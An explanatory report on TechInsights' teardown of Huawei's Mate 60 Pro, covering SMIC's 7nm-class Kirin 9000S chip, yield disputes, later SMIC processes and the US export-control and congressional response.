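# TechInsights' teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro and its effect on US chip export controls

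## What were US export controls meant to stop, and how did the phone appear?

The Chinese company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on 29 August 2023. In early September TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study them, identified the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, as a chip made in China on a 7nm-class process. Since 2019 the United States had used export controls to keep Huawei from obtaining such chips, and later to keep Chinese factories from making them. Although the phone itself posed little threat to American security, officials in Washington worried that a factory able to make its processor could also make advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), which the US government had been trying to keep out of China since October 2022.

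### The companies and the technology

Huawei, a Shenzhen company that sells telecommunications equipment and consumer electronics, was briefly the world's largest phone maker. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs its chips, and for years Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them. Foundries are companies that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is the largest in the world, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the largest in China. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

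Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length, such as 14 nanometres (nm), then 10, 7, 5 and so on. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a lower one means more transistors (the switches that do the computing) in the same area and less electricity for each operation. Phones have little room and small batteries, so phone makers want both gains and tend to adopt a new generation first. AI chips need the same gains because large models require enormous numbers of calculations. According to CSIS, they usually follow about two years later because they are much bigger and so more exposed to manufacturing flaws. A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes chips, holds some 550 phone processors but only a few dozen AI chips, so a flaw that ruins one AI chip wastes far more of the wafer. A new phone processor is therefore an early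 sign of what a factory may later do for AI.

Chipmakers print patterns on a wafer with light, a process called lithography. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A factory can reach 7nm with DUV machines alone if it patterns the finest layers in several steps, and TSMC was doing so in volume by 2018. EUV makes production faster and more reliable.

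### The controls from 2019 to 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. In May 2019 it placed Huawei, HiSilicon and dozens of other affiliates on its Entity List, which names organisations that the government reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules needs a licence. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) set a presumption of denial for applications to supply Huawei. The bureau based the listing mainly on a 13-count indictment, which included charges that Huawei had illegally supplied American goods and financial services to Iran.

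The listing left out many chips made abroad, even those sold by American companies, because it covered only goods subject to US export rules. CSIS reported that Intel and Qualcomm went on supplying Huawei with many types of chip from outside the United States. Meanwhile, HiSilicon designed its own replacements for American chips and had foreign foundries make them, largely on American equipment.

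In May 2020, BIS closed this route by aiming an old rule at Huawei. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced the change, which required foreign foundries to get a licence to knowingly deliver a chip to Huawei if they had used certain American equipment to make it to Huawei's specifications. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips already in production on 15 May.

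Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed and foreign foundries had made, until BIS extended the rule to these in August 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, the rule now applied whenever a listed Huawei company took part in the transaction, as buyer, intermediary or end user, or the item would go into something that Huawei made or ordered, regardless of who had designed the chip. TSMC now needed a BIS licence to supply Huawei. On paper the rule applied to SMIC too. RTHK's *US lawmaker calls for ending Huawei, SMIC exports* (2023) described it as meant to stop any company, anywhere, from using American tools to make a chip for Huawei.

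Huawei had built up a very large stock of chips in the months between the rules, which reduced and delayed the damage to its phone business, but the damage was still severe. Huawei shipped 240.6 million phones in 2019, according to Canalys figures in a Reuters report that TechCentral carried in July 2023. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* estimates that shipments had fallen to about 26 million by 2022, and early in 2023 the company told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year. The comparison slightly overstates the fall, because the 2019 figure includes Honor, a brand that made up nearly a fifth of shipments and that Huawei later sold. But Huawei sold Honor largely to save its remaining chips for more important products, so the controls were partly responsible for that loss too. Huawei could still make 4G phones in quantity, but it could make only limited batches of 5G models, using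 chips from the stockpile.

Once Huawei lost access to TSMC, its best hope for advanced chips was SMIC, and the United States had already begun to limit what SMIC could buy. In 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer widely reported to be SMIC. Washington could require its own licence for the sale only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and a Commerce Department audit found that they did not, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. US officials therefore lobbied the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who received a US intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The American ambassador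 publicly confirmed the pressure the following January, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

The machine had been stuck in the Netherlands for well over a year by December 2020, the date that some later accounts, including Hogan's *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (2023), give for the EUV ban. ASML maintains that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It repeated this in June 2026, after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested to its executives that one might be running there. No evidence for his suggestion was public, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

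BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited links between SMIC and Chinese military industry. The terms were milder than Huawei's, because a presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm or below. BIS would decide on everything else case by case. Much of the equipment for 7nm production is also used for older processes, so SMIC could keep buying it legally.

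Earlier controls had targeted single companies, but those of 7 October 2022 covered China as a whole. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was concerned that China used advanced chips and supercomputers for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. One part of the rules restricted sales of the most capable AI chips, and another was meant to stop China from making substitutes. Exporters now needed a licence to send goods covered by the rules to any Chinese factory making logic chips, which do computation, at 16nm or 14nm or below with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS would by default deny licences for Chinese-owned factories. Separate thresholds covered memory chips, and American citizens and companies needed a licence even to help such factories.

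Accounts differ on how much these rules were meant to achieve. Hogan says the aim was to freeze China's chip industry at 14nm. CSIS describes a more ambitious aim of pushing the industry back to less advanced chips than that, by cutting advanced factories off from spare parts, software updates and maintenance. SMIC was already past 14nm. It had been selling 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining, which are simpler than phone processors, since July 2022 at the latest. In October, the rules could therefore only work by making SMIC lose an ability it already had.

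### The launch of August 2023

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on its website on Tuesday 29 August for 6,999 yuan (about $960), without advance publicity. According to TechNode's *Huawei springs surprise with early sales of Mate 60 Pro* (2023), the company had never sold its yearly flagship ahead of the launch event. Huawei said it sold the phone early because it had shipped 100 million Mate phones. China Daily's *Huawei Techonologies celebrates over 100 million Mate series phones sold* (2023) reported the same day that Huawei had not disclosed which chip the phone used.

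Huawei also did not advertise the phone as a 5G model. *Domestic tech powers latest Huawei phone* (Zhang, 2023) reported buyers' claims of download speeds above 500 megabits a second, which is typical of 5G. The first batch sold out within hours. Stock also sold quickly when full sales opened on 3 September, and TechNode's *Huawei saw a sellout launch of Mate 60 Pro model* (2023) described long queues outside Huawei's shops. At the formal event on 25 September, Huawei presented a tablet, a smartwatch and a new luxury brand, but still said nothing about the processor.

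Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the controls, was in China when the phone went on sale. She had met her counterpart, Wang Wentao, in Beijing the day before, during a four-day trip that also took her to Shanghai. Chinese state media immediately linked the phone to her visit. On 30 August, Global Times' *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (2023) relayed online comments calling the phone the "best souvenir" for Raimondo. Other commenters recalled 2011, when China first flew its J-20 stealth fighter while the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting. An editorial in the same newspaper said America's "extreme suppression has failed". It also said China would welcome any easing of the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral.

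Social media users extended the joke by casting Raimondo as Huawei's spokeswoman. An account linked to a state television station posted a photograph of her watermarked as taken with a Mate 60 Pro, and the topic drew more than 200 million views. Chinese officials joined the wider campaign. Global Voices' *In China, questions remain ahead of Huawei's launch of Mate 60 phone* (2023) reported that China's consul general in Belfast was among those who shared a cartoon of Huawei as a fighter bullied by the US government.

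### Whether the timing was deliberate

Many people in China assumed that Huawei had picked the release date because of Raimondo, and some American observers agreed. In the ChinaTalk newsletter's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023), Jordan Schneider quoted the China analyst Bill Bishop, who called the release an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo". Schneider agreed with Bishop, arguing that state media would never have celebrated so loudly if Beijing had disapproved of the release or feared that it would upset relations with Washington.

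There is good evidence that Huawei brought the sale forward. TechNode reported at the time that the official unveiling was due in mid-September, and industry observers told the Global Times that Huawei had planned to introduce the phone at an event in the middle or later part of that month. Huawei's reasons are much less certain. Apple was due to present its new iPhone on 12 September, which gave Huawei a commercial reason to go first. TechNode mentioned reports that Huawei was responding to leaks about the phone. Schneider raised the possibility that the company wanted headlines to persuade the Chinese government to keep funding advanced chipmaking, while a new $40 billion state fund was in preparation. The 100 million phones explain little about the timing, because Huawei could have celebrated that milestone on another date.

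The state media coverage Schneider cites is good evidence that Beijing was pleased, but weaker evidence about who chose the date. Newspapers and officials would have had every reason to exploit a lucky overlap in the same way. The competing motives are also compatible with one another. A wish to beat Apple would explain an earlier sale, but not that particular Tuesday. A deliberate snub is plausible, but it is an inference from the coincidence and the reaction to it. Huawei can at most have timed the sale for the visit, because work on designing and mass-producing the processor must have begun long before.

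The chip was also less of a secret than the alarm in Washington suggested. On 12 July, seven weeks before the launch, Reuters reported that Huawei planned to return to 5G phones by the end of the year with chips made by SMIC, citing three research firms that covered the Chinese phone market and had spoken to Huawei's suppliers. TechNode's *Huawei's 5G handset future* (2023) discussed the same rumours in mid-August. That month, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said publicly that its flagship phones were "making a comeback".

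The forecasts were right about the manufacturer and the class of chip, but cautious about how many phones Huawei could make. One firm expected fewer than half of SMIC's chips to work, which would limit Huawei to two to four million 5G phones; another thought ten million was possible. The first firm also expected SMIC to use N+1, its original 7nm-class process, but the Kirin 9000S was made with the more advanced N+2.

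## What did TechInsights find, and how good was the chip?

Huawei had stockpiled chips before the 2020 rules cut it off from TSMC, so the Mate 60 Pro could have contained a leftover Taiwanese processor. TechInsights ruled this out after about a day's work in its Ottawa laboratory. The teardown showed that SMIC had made the Kirin 9000S and what class of process it had used. Analysts disagreed sharply about how many of the chips SMIC could make and at what cost, which the teardown could not determine.

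### What the measurements showed

TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000S's die, the small rectangle of silicon inside the chip's packaging, at 107 mm². The die of the Kirin 9000, Huawei's 2020 flagship processor, made by TSMC, was 105 mm², so the new chip was not simply the old one renamed. It is a little surprising that the sizes are so close, because the same circuits take up more room on a coarser process. Huawei seems to have saved some of that room by simplifying the design. The Kirin 9000 had three cores for AI calculations and its first SMIC-made successors had two, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

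The pitches of the chip were more informative than its size. A pitch is the distance from one feature to the next of the same kind, so it includes both the feature and the gap beside it. TechInsights measured three kinds:

- Gate pitch is the spacing of the gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off.
- Fin pitch is the spacing of the fins, thin upright ridges of silicon through which the current flows.
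- Metal pitch is the spacing of the wires. The lowest layers of wiring matter most, because they connect neighbouring transistors and have to be nearly as fine as the transistors themselves.

When a foundry develops a process, it largely fixes the smallest spacings between repeated features, called pitches, and every chip made on that process shares them. Analysts can therefore identify an unannounced process by measuring these pitches. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9000S was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm process, but that its features were larger than those of the 5nm chips the firm had examined. It concluded that the features matched a 7nm process.

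That result rules out the chip being a leftover Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5nm process. It does not by itself rule out an older TSMC process, since TSMC had also made 7nm chips for Huawei. TechInsights named SMIC as the manufacturer based on "various identifying features" of the die, which it did not list in its announcement.

Dimensions published later support the attribution to SMIC's N+2 process. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57nm on SMIC's next process, N+3, and put this 9.5% below N+2, which implies a gate pitch of about 63nm for N+2. TSMC's N6 process, which kept the pitches of its 7nm predecessor, has a gate pitch of 57nm. The Kirin 9000S therefore belongs to the same class as TSMC's 7nm chips but was made on a different process. SemiAnalysis, which now competes with TechInsights in teardowns and has an incentive to point out its mistakes, also attributes the chip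 to N+2.

The rest of the phone was only partly Chinese. CSIS reported that the memory chips came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the US restrictions and was investigating how Huawei had obtained them. The chips that handle the radio signal, which many observers had thought China could not make, were Chinese, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis report, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023).

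### Why a phone processor was harder than a mining chip

SMIC had already printed features of this size in its earlier 7nm chips, which it made for bitcoin mining on its N+1 process. Those chips lacked dense static random-access memory (SRAM), so they were not evidence that SMIC could make a general-purpose processor. A processor uses SRAM to keep data close to the circuits that work on it. Each bit is normally stored in a cell of six transistors, and designers pack millions of these cells together as tightly as the process allows, so making dense SRAM requires a factory to be very precise.

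TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* described N+2 as the most advanced process capable of supporting a complete phone processor, including SRAM, that the company had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+2's memory cells were larger than those of comparable 7nm-class processes, which seems to be a concession SMIC made to reach that level.

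SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, long before the October 2022 controls. According to CSIS, by 2021 SMIC mainly lacked experience running its equipment and did not necessarily need more machines. CSIS's industry sources also said that SMIC received significant technical advice from foreigners. After October 2022, this advice came only from people not covered by the American rules.

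### How DUV machines reach 7nm

A DUV machine can print lines as close as about 80nm apart in a single exposure. Judging by Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons, the finest wires in N+2 are about 40nm apart, so SMIC cannot print them directly.

The usual method is self-aligned double patterning. The factory prints temporary ridges 80nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each ridge, and removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for every ridge, at half the original spacing, which serve as a stencil for etching the layer below. If the factory repeats the process with these walls as the ridges, it gets four lines for every one it printed. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of N+3 this way, starting with a 128nm pitch and ending at 32nm.

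Each round adds coating and etching steps, and usually more exposures to cut the lines where the circuit needs a gap. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of manufacturing steps for the chip. Patel and colleagues put the number of lithography layers at more than 60, about 40 of them critical.

More steps create more chances for error. A new pattern may land slightly to one side of the pattern beneath it, and uneven film produces uneven lines. Ahmad and Wagner saw signs of such errors in N+3, where the finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24nm in width.

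The extra steps needed without EUV add less to the cost than their number might suggest. Patel and colleagues estimated that making a 5nm process without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55% to 60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so they put the total increase at roughly 20%, before counting the additional chips that fail. A 5nm process needs more multi-patterning than a 7nm one.

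Multi-patterning also takes up machine time. Patel and colleagues cautiously assumed that one DUV machine exposes 165 layers an hour, so a wafer with 60 layers needs about 22 minutes of machine time. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 such machines. These could process about 30,000 wafers a month if they ran without a break. TSMC had raised its 7nm production to more than 100,000 wafers a month with the same family of machines, so the method did not rule out large volumes.

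### The dispute over yield

A wafer costs the same to make however many of its chips work, so a low yield makes each usable chip more expensive. Estimates of SMIC's yield in 2023 differed so widely that they supported opposite conclusions about the phone.

In CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, Matthew Schleich and William Alan Reinsch gave one of the lowest yield estimates, writing that yield "could be as low as 15 percent" without citing a source. Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's longer analysis of the phone, reported a yield of roughly 50%, based on unnamed industry sources. For comparison, he cited 76% for TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017.

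Patel and colleagues dismissed talk of a 10% yield as nonsense and called SMIC's yield good. Their sources in China reported about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around twice the level of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. They admitted that this was hearsay but also cited indirect evidence. The transistors and wires looked clean and regular in TechInsights' published images, and posts on Chinese forums suggested that one Mate 60 Pro performed much like another. A factory with many marginal chips often has to relax its tests to sell enough of them, which makes phones of the same model perform differently. But nobody had yet compared many phones under controlled conditions, and regular features in a few images are weak evidence of quality across a whole wafer.

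A standard formula makes the estimates comparable. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. The Kirin 9000S has an area of 1.07 cm², so 0.14 defects per square centimetre would mean a yield of about 86%.

Allen's estimate of SMIC's potential output shows how much the number of working chips depended on yield. He assumed 35,000 wafers a month and 550 chips per wafer, which gives 231 million chips a year if every chip works (35,000 × 550 × 12). The table applies each yield estimate to that total.

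| Estimate | Yield | Defects per cm² | Chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleich and Reinsch, CSIS | 15% | 1.8 | 35 million |
| Allen, CSIS | 50% | 0.65 | 116 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 86% | 0.14 | 199 million |

The two higher estimates may be compatible. The formula accounts only for chips ruined by defects, but some defect-free chips still run too slowly or use too much power to sell. Patel and colleagues called the share of defect-free chips that meet the speed and power requirements the more important unknown. If that share was a little under 60%, a defect density of 0.14 would produce Allen's overall yield of 50%.

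The wafer figure was also a target. According to one of Allen's sources, SMIC's two advanced factories together processed 35,000 wafers a month in 2023, but only about a third of those were for 7nm chips. At that rate, SMIC could make at most about 77 million chips a year, or 38 million at a yield of 50%. Huawei reportedly expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors, so it needed SMIC to expand production, improve its yield or both.

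### Production "at scale"

On 19 September 2023, three weeks after the phone went on sale, Raimondo said the United States had "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale. Her claim about the evidence was defensible at that point, when the public had only analysts' estimates and reports of queues outside shops. Schleich and Reinsch took it as confirmation of a stronger view. They expected 7nm production to be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term, and thought the new phone might make up only a small fraction of Huawei's shipments.

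At a briefing in Shanghai on 13 October 2026, Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. 凤凰网科技's *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the briefing, refers to devices in general, and Huawei also sells a laptop with a Kirin chip, so the total is not quite a count of phones. But phones probably account for most of it, because the product lines Huawei named (Mate, Pura, nova and Enjoy) are best known as phones. Huawei gave no breakdown by year or by chip.

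Even allowing for some exaggeration, this is production at scale, which makes a persistently low yield hard to believe, though the yield may have been very low at the start. At 550 chips per wafer and a yield of 15%, SMIC would have needed about 33,700 wafers a month for three years to supply 100 million processors. That is nearly all its planned 7nm capacity, leaving almost nothing for other customers or for AI chips. At a 50% yield, it would have needed about 10,100 a month, which is close to what Allen's source said it was already processing in 2023. Some of Huawei's later chips are larger, which raises both wafer counts.

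The optimists of 2023 were also partly wrong. The total averages a little over 30 million Kirin devices a year, so Huawei probably fell well short of 60 million Kirin phones in 2024. In three years, it shipped less than half as many Kirin devices as the phones it sold in 2019 alone. Its position in China has nonetheless recovered. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Huawei led the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026, with 22.6% of shipments.

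### Years behind

Raimondo said in April 2024 that the chip was years behind American ones, and she was right about the manufacturing process. SMIC reached volume production of 7nm phone processors about five years after TSMC, and in September 2023 Apple announced an iPhone with a 3nm chip.

The gap in performance was smaller. Patel and colleagues judged that the Kirin 9000S performed about as well as Qualcomm processors one to two years old. They also compared the Arm A510, a small core used in both Huawei's chip and a 2022 Qualcomm chip made on a newer Samsung process. The two versions were about equal in speed and power use, though the comparison makes SMIC's process look somewhat better than it was because Samsung's had problems. Allen thought the design was at least as good as the best Western phone chips of the 7nm era. Huawei had also put the 5G modem on the same die as the processor,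 which Apple did not expect to do for another three years.

SMIC then took more than two years to move beyond N+2. Huawei's next two flagship phone processors used the same process, and so did the Kirin X90, a laptop chip rumoured to be made on a 5nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) disproved the rumour that June. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had made the Kirin 9030, which appeared late in 2025, on N+3. This process improved on N+2 but was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC used equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

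Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 in detail with TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that uses EUV, and their figures also allow a comparison with N+2. Density depends largely on gate pitch and cell height, which is the height of the rows in which designers arrange transistors.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
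| Finest metal pitch | about 40nm | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. To do this without EUV, SMIC uses quadruple patterning in places where N6 needs only double patterning. Schleich and Reinsch had written that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on going smaller than 7nm, but N+3 shows that SMIC could still make progress.

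Huawei had matched the density of N6, but its competitors had moved on to newer processes. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like leading Android phone chips from three years earlier. It was further behind in efficiency. One of Apple's low-power cores performed 20% better in integer calculations than Huawei's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt compared with 4.5 watts.

In September 2023 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei and SMIC to have "a true 5nm based chip in 2025 or 2026" if the restrictions stayed as they were. They meant N+3, which they thought could exceed 130 million transistors per mm². N+3 arrived on time but fell about 13% short of that density. However, governments had tightened the restrictions in the meantime, so the forecast's condition was not met. Ahmad, who worked on both reports, now estimates with Wagner that only a hypothetical N+4 would match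 TSMC's 5nm process, and that it would be harder to develop than N+3.

In September 2026 Huawei tried another way to increase density. The Kirin 9050 Pro splits circuits across two dies bonded face to face, which shortens the wires between the parts of each circuit. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims 55% more transistors per square millimetre than in the previous generation at the same process node. This raises Huawei's own figure from 155 million to 238 million. Neither figure can be compared with those in the table, because Huawei counts differently and, for the new chip, divides the transistors on both dies by the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner calculated that an AMD data centre chip would reach 460 million by Huawei's method.

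A teardown by the technology channel Geekerwan found no new manufacturing process in the Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reported that SMIC made the chip's computing die on N+3 and its second die, which holds much of the memory, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Each die measures about 121 mm², so together they use more than twice as much silicon as the Mate 60 Pro's processor. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the new chip had narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to about three, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

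## What did Congress demand, and what did the Commerce Department do?

Some Republicans in Congress were unhappy with the Commerce Department before the Mate 60 Pro appeared. On 18 August 2023, eleven days before the phone went on sale, four of them wrote to Raimondo about her upcoming trip to China (Senator Hagerty's office, 2023). Bloomberg had reported that the trip might produce a joint working group on American controls on advanced chips, and the four called it "deeply inappropriate" to give China any influence over those controls. They asked her to declare before leaving that the controls were "non-negotiable" and that China should expect more of them.

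Two of the four, Mike Gallagher and Michael McCaul, led the criticism after the phone came out. Gallagher chaired the House select committee on China, and McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS.

### The demands

On 5 September Jake Sullivan, the White House national security adviser, said the government needed more information about the chip before making "any definitive comments", according to Radio Free Asia (2023). The next day Gallagher said that SMIC had probably needed American technology to make the chip and so might have violated the Foreign Direct Product Rule. He called for an end to all US technology exports to SMIC and Huawei, RTHK reported.

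On 14 September ten House Republicans, including the chairs of four committees, sent a longer list to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published the letter. Its signatories wanted the administration to:

1. create a sanctions programme for Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, and place SMIC and Huawei under full blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it;
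2. bar imports of SMIC's chips, particularly those that pose security risks, under a law that allows import restrictions as a penalty for breaking export controls;
3. put SMIC, Huawei and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List and apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to them;
4. deny all licences to supply Huawei, its subsidiaries and businesses it had sold, such as Honor;
5. deny all licences to supply SMIC, including those for older kinds of chipmaking;
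6. revoke every existing licence for either company;
7. pursue criminal charges against executives of both.

Senator Marco Rubio wrote to Raimondo the same day (Senator Rubio's office, 2023). He too wanted the department to revoke Huawei's licences and apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to SMIC, and he also asked it to list Huawei's main Chinese suppliers other than SMIC. Rubio was more careful about the evidence than the House members. He allowed that the chip might have come from an old, uneconomic process or from stockpiled or smuggled foreign supplies, but thought the controls had failed in any case.

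### Whether SMIC broke the law

The House letter accused SMIC of selling chips to Huawei without a required licence, and BIS of letting SMIC obtain American technology it should not have had. It did not separate the two accusations, which need different evidence. McCaul later added that SMIC was breaking the terms of its suppliers' licences.

The accusation about sales to Huawei rests on the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) covers a chip sold to Huawei if any equipment essential to making or testing the chip is a direct product of certain American technology or software, regardless of when the factory bought that equipment. SMIC could have bought every machine legally, years before the controls of October 2022, and still have needed a licence to sell Huawei the Kirin 9000S.

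The rule also applies even though both companies are Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of answers to exporters' questions, confirms that the rule covers transfers within a single country. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case if the item supported only 4G or older networks, and applied a presumption of denial to everything else. Since the Kirin 9000S has a built-in 5G modem, BIS would by default have refused a licence for it.

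In CSIS's longer analysis, Allen thought a violation was likely because every 7nm factory in the world relies on controlled American technology. His industry sources said that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment that such a factory needs. Huawei had probably also used American software to design the chip. It had announced its own design tools for 14nm chips only in March 2023, too late for a 7nm phone processor that went on sale in August. American suppliers had been unable to renew Huawei's software licences since 2020, and Allen's sources thought the company had most likely used a pirated copy.

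This is a strong circumstantial case, and the Commerce Department partly accepted it. One of its officials said in early 2024 that SMIC might have broken US law if it had supplied the chip, as Hawkins and Wasson recalled in *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked* (2024). But even if SMIC had broken the law, it would be hard to punish. In 2023 BIS had fined the American company Seagate $300 million for violating the same rule by selling hard drives to Huawei. Seagate had assets and business in the United States to protect, whereas SMIC's factories and executives were mostly in China, where American officials could not seize property or arrest anyone. Allen argued, however, that if Washington did nothing, firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe would feel unfairly treated, because they would be expected to obey rules that Chinese companies could ignore.

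The evidence that SMIC also obtained equipment illegally is weaker. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC bought machines supposedly for 28nm production, an older process, and moved them to its 7nm lines. One of Allen's sources called the diversion of spare parts and materials "rampant". Others said the rumours about whole machines were entirely false, and that third parties, not American firms, were diverting the parts. Several sources also described a network of shell companies that bought American goods for SMIC. Allen had no proof either way, but thought the government should investigate immediately.

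### "Hundreds of billions of dollars"

The House letter also accused BIS of granting licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control, "such as SMIC". The public record does not support that figure. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* put the total at almost $103 billion. A later release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed about $23 billion more for listed Chinese companies, approved in early 2022. Together these approvals come to about $126 billion, of which SMIC's known share was a third. Approvals in other months may have raised the total.

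The value of approved licences can also exceed what suppliers actually sell. A licence lets a supplier ship goods up to a certain value, generally over four years, and BIS has said that exporters leave a substantial number of licences partly unused, according to VnExpress. Trade data suggest that the gap was wide in SMIC's case. In June and July 2023, when Chinese chipmakers were buying unusually heavily, China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking machines, a rate of $30 billion a year. SMIC's suppliers had received licences for $42 billion worth of goods in six months. The comparison is rough, because the licences also covered parts and materials, which the import figure excludes, but it shows that the $42 billion is not a measure of what SMIC bought.

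BIS approved more than nine in ten applications to supply SMIC and 69% of those to supply Huawei, the Deccan Herald reported. BIS pointed out that companies mostly apply when they expect to succeed, so high approval rates do not show that officials would have approved any application. The period also spanned the Trump and Biden administrations. Biden officials handled applications to supply SMIC under a Trump administration policy that did not presume denial for most goods.

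The critics had a stronger case about checking. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report of December 2023 found that America's two export control officers in China had averaged only 55 checks a year on about 4,000 active licences. *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue* (Xie, 2023) quotes the committee as saying that BIS had therefore verified less than 0.01% of licences. The committee's figures work out to about 1.4%, which is still very low for a system that depends on buyers keeping their promises.

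### How SMIC could buy most of its tools legally

Allen attributed SMIC's progress to the rules before October 2022, which had blocked very little. Almost no equipment apart from EUV machines met the "uniquely required" test in SMIC's 2020 listing. Allen's sources said more than 90% of the equipment can sometimes be reused between 14nm and 7nm production. SMIC had offered 14nm chips since 2019, so it already had nearly everything it needed for 7nm. Exporters could truthfully tell BIS that their machines had other uses, and BIS often approved their applications.

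McCaul and Rubio had warned the Commerce Department in December 2020, days after the listing, that the wording might restrict almost nothing.

BIS did become stricter. According to Allen's sources, it denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021. But the rules for SMIC covered only goods of US origin, and American companies made much of their equipment in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, so some purchases needed no licence. The October 2022 controls reached further, but older licences remained valid. SMIC could also turn to foreign suppliers. Japan's controls took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and Dutch companies had until 1 January 2024 to complete deliveries they already had licences for. China's imports of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023 were 72% higher than a year earlier, and most came from Japan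 and the Netherlands.

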